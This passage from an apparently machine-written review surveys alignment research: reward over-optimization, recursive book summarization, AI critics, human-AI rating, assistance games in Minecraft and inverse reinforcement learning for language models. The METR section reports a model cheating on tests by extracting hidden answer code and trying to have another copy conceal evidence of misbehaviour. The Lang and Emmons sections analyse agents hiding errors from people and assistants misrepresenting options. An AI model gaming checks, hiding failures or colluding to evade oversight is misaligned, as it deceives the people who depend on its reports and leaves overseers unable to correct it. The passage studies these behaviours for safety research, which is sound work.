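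A larger budget $K$ lets the policy make fuller use of the data, but past some point the extra freedom mostly lets it exploit the proxy's errors. The best $K$ therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The formula comes from treating alignment as a selection problem, in which the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve and comparisons help to find a good one. The best of $m$ draws improves only with the square root of $\log m$, because outstanding answers are rare. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 12%, if one ignores the constants in the formula.

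Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof is more restrictive than the experiment because it assumes that the answers' true scores are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about answers that haven't been compared. Neural reward models are meant to generalize to such answers, so the formula's good fit is somewhat surprising and may not hold for reward models that generalize better.

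In all these experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so it cannot be fooled the way people were when they watched OpenAI's robot hand. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and mention recursive reward modeling as one way to reduce the remaining difference between what people approve and what they want.

### Judging a book from summaries

The agenda's fantasy novelist would have needed assistants to summarize its drafts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried something similar at OpenAI with real novels, which were on average more than 100,000 words long:

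1. A program cuts the book into short passages, and a language model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries together, and the model summarizes them again.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

A single model wrote the summaries at every level. It learned first by imitating human-written summaries and then from comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer had. Labelers comparing higher-level summaries read the lower-level summaries instead of the book. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

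For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which could not have been in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best version got 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15%. Its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average and often read like lists of events.

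The assistant's mistakes accumulated, a possibility raised in the agenda. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any of the separate steps, and training on all levels worked no better than training only on the opening passages and their joint summary. One passage of *Pride and Prejudice* mentions someone asking for a character's hand. The model took this for a marriage proposal because the passage didn't show that the request was for a dance. A labeler comparing higher-level summaries had only this wrong version to judge by, so she would have marked down a summary that corrected it.

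Summaries also lose some information because it doesn't look important in any single passage. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter, and a resentment that builds up over many scenes may be too slight in each scene to mention in its summary.

Wu and colleagues call their method a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the person judging. That seems fair, and theirs is the only experiment here with several levels. But the 2018 proposal split up only the assessment, while Wu and colleagues also split up the summarizing, so the model writing the final summary had never processed the whole book. Some of the errors come from that choice and are weak evidence about assisted judging.

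### Critics for summaries and code

Another kind of assistant points out mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize short summaries about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The models learned by imitating criticisms people had written. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either without help or while viewing up to eight of the model's criticisms.

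Labelers with help from the model found about 50% more flaws. When they judged the model's own summaries, they criticized 78% of them, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether labelers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of these misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so labelers with help produced more criticism of nearly the same quality.

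That is a real improvement, although people with help still missed more than half the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that a model sometimes gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether an answer had flaws, but did not produce a criticism that explained them. They found no clear sign that this gap between detecting flaws and explaining them closes in larger models. An assistant with this gap fails to tell the labeler about some problems it can detect.

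In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to reward modeling. To know which criticisms were correct, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train their critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF.

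CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

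In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism at hand and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. People who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic did so in 6% of cases. The comparison probably overstates how much the critic improves a reviewer's judgment, because the critic had already singled out the first group of answers, though finding answers that deserve a second look is useful in itself.

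The researchers didn't train a new version of ChatGPT on the improved judgments, because that would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and pointed out that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent errors. They described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. In the agenda's terms, CriticGPT is agent $A_1$, and the experiment stops before anyone uses it to train $A_2$.

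### Combining human and AI raters

A model that can criticize answers can also label them without a person. In Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, people write the rules and a language model judges answers by them. The experiments with gold models show that the exponential comparison formula works just as well on labels from a model, but the reward model then learns the labeling model's mistakes instead of those of human labelers.

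Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared the two sources of labels at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

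The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people rate only those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Next, Jain and colleagues gave people different amounts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but made them significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Only one version significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It gave people search results and selected quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It may have worked because it left people to decide what the evidence showed.

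The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who had seen the quotes. Part of the increase over 89.3% may have come from practice, since the assisted ratings were collected later from the same pool of people. By the final round, unassisted people averaged 82.7% on the full set. Quotes then made no significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

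The table compares the four experiments on assisted judging.

| Study | What people judged | Without help | With help | Levels of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Summaries of books | Requires reading the book | Requires reading lower-level summaries | Several |
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted flaws found in summaries | 27% | 45% | One |
| McAleese and colleagues | "Flawless" answers marked down on review | 6% | 24% of those the critic flagged | One |
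| Jain and colleagues | Accuracy on sentences the AI was unsure about | 69.3% | 73.3% | One |

These gains are larger than general research on human-AI teams would suggest. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which such teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Jain and colleagues' combination of people and AI beat either alone because they could identify cases where people were still the better judges. Those cases may become rarer as AI raters improve, but Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, partly because human values change and partly because a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

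### Tasks that no single expert can judge

In all the one-level experiments, somebody could establish the right answer, but the agenda was more concerned with tasks where nobody can. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy on questions that go beyond any one expert's knowledge, using partial answers known as complementary labels. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say that it isn't heart disease.

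In the simplest case, a question has five possible answers and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. If an AI answers incorrectly 20% of the time, its answer will be the one ruled out in 5% of cases. Multiplying that 5% by four gives the error rate, though the estimate is noisier than one from full labels. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used to evaluate novels or research papers.

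Splitting up open-ended work is harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging whether an AI agent is secretly working against its developers. Part of that judgment is deciding how relevant an experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear whether this is true of such research. The book summaries are a reason for caution, because errors added up there even though each step was easy to judge.

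Recursive reward modeling remains a proposal in the current literature. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it alongside critics, debate between AI systems and Constitutional AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using in production any of these kinds of methods, known as scalable oversight. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so unreported uses are possible.

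### Cheating on automatic tests

Automatic tests are still a proxy reward, even though they have no learned errors to exploit. The developer wants working software, and a model can pass the tests without producing any.

In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite, which METR (2026) had enlarged that January, contains 228 software tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours.

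GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
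|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the first puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The last amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the attempts doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

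This is strong evidence that a capable model can game automatic checks, but weaker evidence about training, since METR observed the cheating in an evaluation and didn't trace its origin. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, if a developer used the same tests as a reward, successful cheating would receive the same reward as honest work, and reinforcement learning would make cheating more common. In the agenda's terms, extracting a hidden answer is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the scoring program still works as designed.

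The Atari agents that missed the key on purpose had no way of hiding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's record is more worrying in this respect. OpenAI told METR about incidents that included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents, and credited extensive monitoring and the decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

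### The five challenges in 2026

Most of this work concerns the first three challenges in the agenda: the amount of feedback, the feedback distribution and reward hacking. There is less evidence on the other two.

Unacceptable outcomes are easier to avoid when a model only writes text, since a person can reject a bad email before sending it. That protection disappears once the model can send emails itself. ReQueST was designed for such dangers, but its successes so far have been in simulated environments.

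The reward-result gap, in which an agent behaves badly despite a correct reward model, is hard to isolate because no language model has had a reward model known to be correct. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling led to somewhat different gold scores at the same proxy score. This hints indirectly at the gap, because the result depends on the optimization method as well as the reward.

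| Challenge | Evidence so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Tens of thousands of comparisons can train a useful language model, but each further increase brings a smaller gain | Strong for usefulness; moderate for the size of later gains, which researchers measured with simulated labelers |
| Feedback distribution | Reward models become unreliable as answers move away from the training data, and new comparisons help | Strong for the problem; good in Atari but limited in language models for the remedy |
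| Reward hacking | Over-optimization occurs with and without a separate reward model, and models also cheat on automatic tests | Strong that the problem persists; no general solution |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Asking about hypothetical behavior works in simulation, and Sparrow still broke rules in 8% of conversations designed to make it do so | Weak for agents that act outside a simulation |
| Reward-result gap | Pretraining makes exploration easier, and different ways of optimizing the same reward model give different results | Weak and indirect |

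## 2020–2026: Assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning on larger problems

Language reward models learn from one kind of evidence, people's comparisons of answers. CHAI's researchers had been collecting other kinds of evidence, and in 2020 Jeon and colleagues showed that a single formula covers many of them. Their colleagues also kept working on larger assistance games.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

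The formula needs two ingredients. One is the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person chose from, whether or not anybody listed them for her. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behavior. If $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$, the probability that she chooses option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

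Jeon and colleagues call this a reward-rational choice. When a person compares two clips, the clips are the options and each stands for itself, so the formula becomes the one used in the Atari experiments.

Switching a robot off is a less obvious case. The owner can switch it off, after which it stands still, or let it carry on. Suppose a robot in the puddle gridworld is about to take the straight route and its owner switches it off before it moves. Standing still is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 8 if the puddle is harmless, 4 if it costs 4 points and −4 if it costs 12. With $\beta = 1$, she would switch the robot off 98% of the time if the puddle costs 12 points, 2% of the time if it costs 4 and almost never if it is harmless. The robot can infer that the puddle is much worse than it thought, and avoid it tomorrow even if nobody is there to switch it off.

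| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Any path | The path itself |
| Proxy reward | Any reward function she could have written | The robot's behavior in training under that reward function |
| State of a room | Any state the room could be in | The pasts that lead to that state |
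| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Standing still or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any instruction she could have given | The paths that obey it |

The instructions a person could have given but didn't are also evidence of what they want. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

Ordinary RLHF infers rewards only from comparisons, even when developers also have demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that chose which kind of feedback to request, and found that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons were most informative later, for refining the robot's estimate of the reward. Using more kinds of feedback requires the designer to guess which options the person was choosing from. If she guesses wrong, the robot may infer the wrong reward.

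### When people can't see what happened

A comparison stands for the two clips only if the person can see everything in them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, asked what RLHF learns when she can't. Let $\vec{s}$ be what happened, $O(\vec{s})$ the part she saw, $G$ the true return, and $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))$ the probability she gives to $\vec{s}\,'$ having happened. She then judges behavior by

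$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}\,').$$

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, so it trains the agent to look good to her.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a computer and can suppress error messages, and the person reads only the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, a failure is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the person will have to hunt for the problem. Half of all attempts succeed. Reporting errors is worth 1 point on average and hiding them 0.5, so the agent should report them.

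But if the log shows nothing, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and 90% that it never tried. She therefore values such a log at −0.5, compared with −4 for a visible error. By her estimate, hiding errors is worth 2.75 on average, so RLHF teaches the agent to do it. Hiding errors stops being the better choice only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

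Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, is putting too much effort into looking good, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants to prove that an installation worked. They proved that when observations are deterministic, a policy that is optimal under $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not truly optimal must show at least one of the two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The argument also applies to DPO.

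One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the person giving feedback believes. This correction was tested in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy. It produced the optimal policy in three of them, though one of those successes was luck according to the researchers' theory. In some cases, the person's feedback leaves the reward ambiguous even if the algorithm knows their beliefs exactly. With real people, someone would also have to find out what those beliefs are.

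*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar installation into an assistance game. This time, logging is off and the assistant can turn it on. The person can then run an experiment, which earns both of them 1 point if the installation worked and loses them 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and they get nothing. With a log, she runs it only after a success and they average half a point. The best assistant turns logging on because its reward depends on the experiment's result, not on her rating of the installation.

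Sharing her reward doesn't always make it open, though. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why a perfectly aligned assistant might withhold information:

- It may know something it can't say. If it can't tell her which software versions are compatible, it can remove the others from the list.
- It may want to learn her preferences. It could misrepresent the machines on offer so that her choice reveals which type she prefers.
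- She may make more mistakes with more information. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary says which is better, and the full manual also says by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often picks the wrong command when the difference is only 1.

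If the person is rational, free two-way communication makes the first two cases unnecessary. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. The second case is uncomfortable because most users would call it lying, even if the assistant did it for their benefit.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The theory gives a reason to prefer assistance games, but earlier researchers had solved only games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals (*AssistanceZero*, 2025).

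In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. She can see the plan, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does. The world has 11×10×10 positions, each with one of ten block types including air, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. If $d(s, \theta)$ is the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken to turn state $s$ into house $\theta$, both players receive

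$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The plans came from houses that people had built for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them out of training.

Solving the original form of the game means finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. This avoids DeepMind's objection that designers can't tell users which strategy to follow, but the quality of the human model then limits how good the assistant can be.

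The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The assistant built none of the house, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong and it learned not to place any. Extensive tuning raised its share of the house to 7%. Part of that gain came from rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warn could teach it to prevent the person from building so that it can earn the reward instead.

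Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by looking ahead. AlphaZero has to know what each move earns and what position it leads to. In an assistance game, the first depends on the hidden goal and the second on what the human does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict both. From the history of the game so far, it outputs:

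- a recommended action for the assistant,
- the total reward to expect from now on,
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house,
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

Before each move, the program simulates many possible continuations:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favoring those that the network recommends, that have scored well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
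2. It draws an action for the human from the predicted probabilities.
3. It estimates the reward and moves to the resulting state.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. It then adds the network's estimate of the remaining reward and updates the scores of the actions that led there.

The assistant then favors the actions that the simulations tried most often. The estimated reward in step 3 is an average over possible houses,

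$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history and $h'$ is the history after both actions. If the network is 80% sure that a position needs a brick, placing one is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points. If it is 40% sure, the brick is worth −0.2 and the assistant does better to wait. The human's simulated action is part of $h'$, so the search takes into account that her next move will reveal more about the house.

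After each batch of games, the network trains to match the results of the search, the rewards that followed, the true plan and the human's real moves. With an imitation-based human model, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158. It did as well with the search switched off after training.

### Which model of the human?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people playing 18 games. Two models that only maximized reward, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational, built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. This is a problem for the Boltzmann formula, which the field has relied on since its early days.

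Behavior cloning, by contrast, predicted individual moves well but completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined behavior cloning with search, which completed up to 92%. As in Overcooked, an agent's performance depended heavily on its training partner, and a few hours of recordings were enough to build a useful partner.

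The researchers also trained two assistants in ways that resemble language-model training. The first worked like code autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plans, and it acted only when confident. They made the second by fine-tuning the first on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows results with the best human model.

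| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others like them.

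This is strong evidence that researchers can solve assistance games far larger than the cooking games of 2018. But the task is easier than the figure of $10^{400}$ suggests, because the network predicts each position separately and doesn't have to list whole houses. The simulator also supplies an exact score for every block, which a conversation doesn't.

The comparison with language-model training is weaker, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games to learn from and no assistant was trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for language compares single replies, whereas more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and nobody can say whether a step left is better than a step up. That is a fair reason to leave RLHF out, but the experiment therefore can't show that assistance games are better than RLHF.

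### Learning to ask

An assistant that is unsure of the user's goal can often learn it with less effort by asking than by watching. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts her customer records, and the assistant is 60% sure she wants them sorted by name rather than by date. The right program is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 point. Guessing yields 6 points on average, and asking yields 9. With these values, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

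According to Laidlaw and colleagues, standard RLHF doesn't reward asking clarifying questions well, because it trains a model to produce single replies that raters like. A labeler comparing a finished program with a question is likely to see the question as only a delay. In an assistance game, the model is scored at the end of the conversation, after the answer to its question has proved useful. Emmons and colleagues point to small experiments by Woodward, Finn and Hausman, in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways of asking and answering questions without being specifically rewarded for it.

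In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a person walks through a maze to a target that the learner doesn't know, and the learner decides which doors to unlock. Different doors make her take different routes, and each route rules out different targets, so the learner can use its choice of doors to find out where she is going. In mazes and random MDPs, a learner that chose its actions partly to get this kind of information estimated the reward much better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did.

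Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model this way, though they haven't tried it. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the conversation had completed the task described. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the simulated user can't see in full, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

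They expect less deception under this scheme, because fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. That seems only partly right. Even with access to the user's goal, the judge might misjudge whether the assistant's claims were true, and a policy can exploit those errors just as it exploits a reward model's. The simulated user would also have to be vague and forgetful in the ways real users are, or the assistant would learn to ask the wrong questions.

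### Inferring rewards from text

Researchers have tested inverse reinforcement learning more directly on language models. Developers normally fine-tune a model on good answers by raising the probability of each token, given the correct text before it. In use, the model continues its own text, so a small mistake can leave it with text unlike any in the examples, where it makes further mistakes.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added, their method minimizes the average over the example texts of

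$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s') \big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective. In the second, $v(s)$ is the value of the text so far, calculated from the model's outputs. If one treats the model as a Boltzmann-rational writer, the expression in brackets is the writer's implied reward for each token. Squaring it penalizes large rewards, much like Ng and Russell's preference for small ones. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only ordinary fine-tuning. The values connect each token to what comes after it, and training doesn't require the model to generate any text.

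Models with up to 3 billion parameters did slightly better on summarization, translation and school mathematics with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, and their answers were more varied. The gains were larger with small datasets and long answers. Each update took 4% to 44% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning. Generating new text during training made the answers even more varied but barely improved accuracy, and it often took longer than the update. An older adversarial method was much harder to keep stable.

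Wulfmeier and colleagues also measured how closely the inferred rewards agreed with standard scores in ranking answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For a version of the method that generated some text during training, agreement was 0.64 for one measure of summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, against roughly 0 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the summary measure was ROUGE, a poor substitute for human judgment, and the researchers didn't train a new model on the inferred rewards. The results support inverse reinforcement learning as a better way to imitate, but they are much weaker evidence that it can discover what people want.

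Sun and van der Schaar surveyed the subject in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Much of the newer work tries to learn a reward for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell a model's answers from an expert's, while the model learns to make its answers look like the expert's. Both write out their reasoning first. Bahdanau and colleagues' reward model for block arrangements learned from a similar contrast. According to *Escaping the Verifier*, Sun and van der Schaar showed that such a classifier can also pick the best of several answers.

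In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for the steps of an expert's written reasoning instead of having a model copy them. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward function from demonstrations, as code that a person can read and correct. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, gridworld instructions and tasks on an Android phone. The method hasn't been applied to judging prose, where a short program would struggle to capture what makes an answer good.

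### Should assistance games replace RLHF?

RLHF and assistance games are more closely related than the debate between their supporters suggests. Emmons and colleagues note that one can see RLHF as a way of solving an assistance game in which the human can only say which of two options she prefers. The supporters disagree about how much more of the game is worth modeling.

The case for modeling more is strongest for long tasks that a user specifies badly and can't fully inspect. An agent that works for hours on a computer produces logs nobody reads, and Lang and colleagues predict that RLHF will reward hidden failures in such cases. More comparisons from people with the same limited view won't help. An assistance game at least sets the right objective, since the assistant gains nothing from an unearned good impression, and it gives the assistant a reason to ask when it is unsure.

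But somebody has to supply that objective during training. In Minecraft, the simulator supplied the plan. For a language assistant, developers would need a realistic simulated user, a representative set of goals and a reliable judge, and a mistake in any of them would affect the assistant's behavior. RLHF needs only people who can compare answers, and developers can repair some of its faults without replacing it. Lang and colleagues suggest adding a few expensive evaluations by people who see everything, or letting evaluators question the model about what it did. Inverse reinforcement learning is more complex than plain imitation and has so far brought only modest gains over it.

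Present evidence gives developers good reason to worry about RLHF on such tasks but little reason to expect an assistance game to do better in practice. A useful experiment would train the same language model with each method, on tasks where the researchers know what each user wants and the user sees only part of the work. It should also include RLHF on whole conversations, because much of any advantage of the assistance game might come from scoring the conversation at its end rather than from modeling the user.
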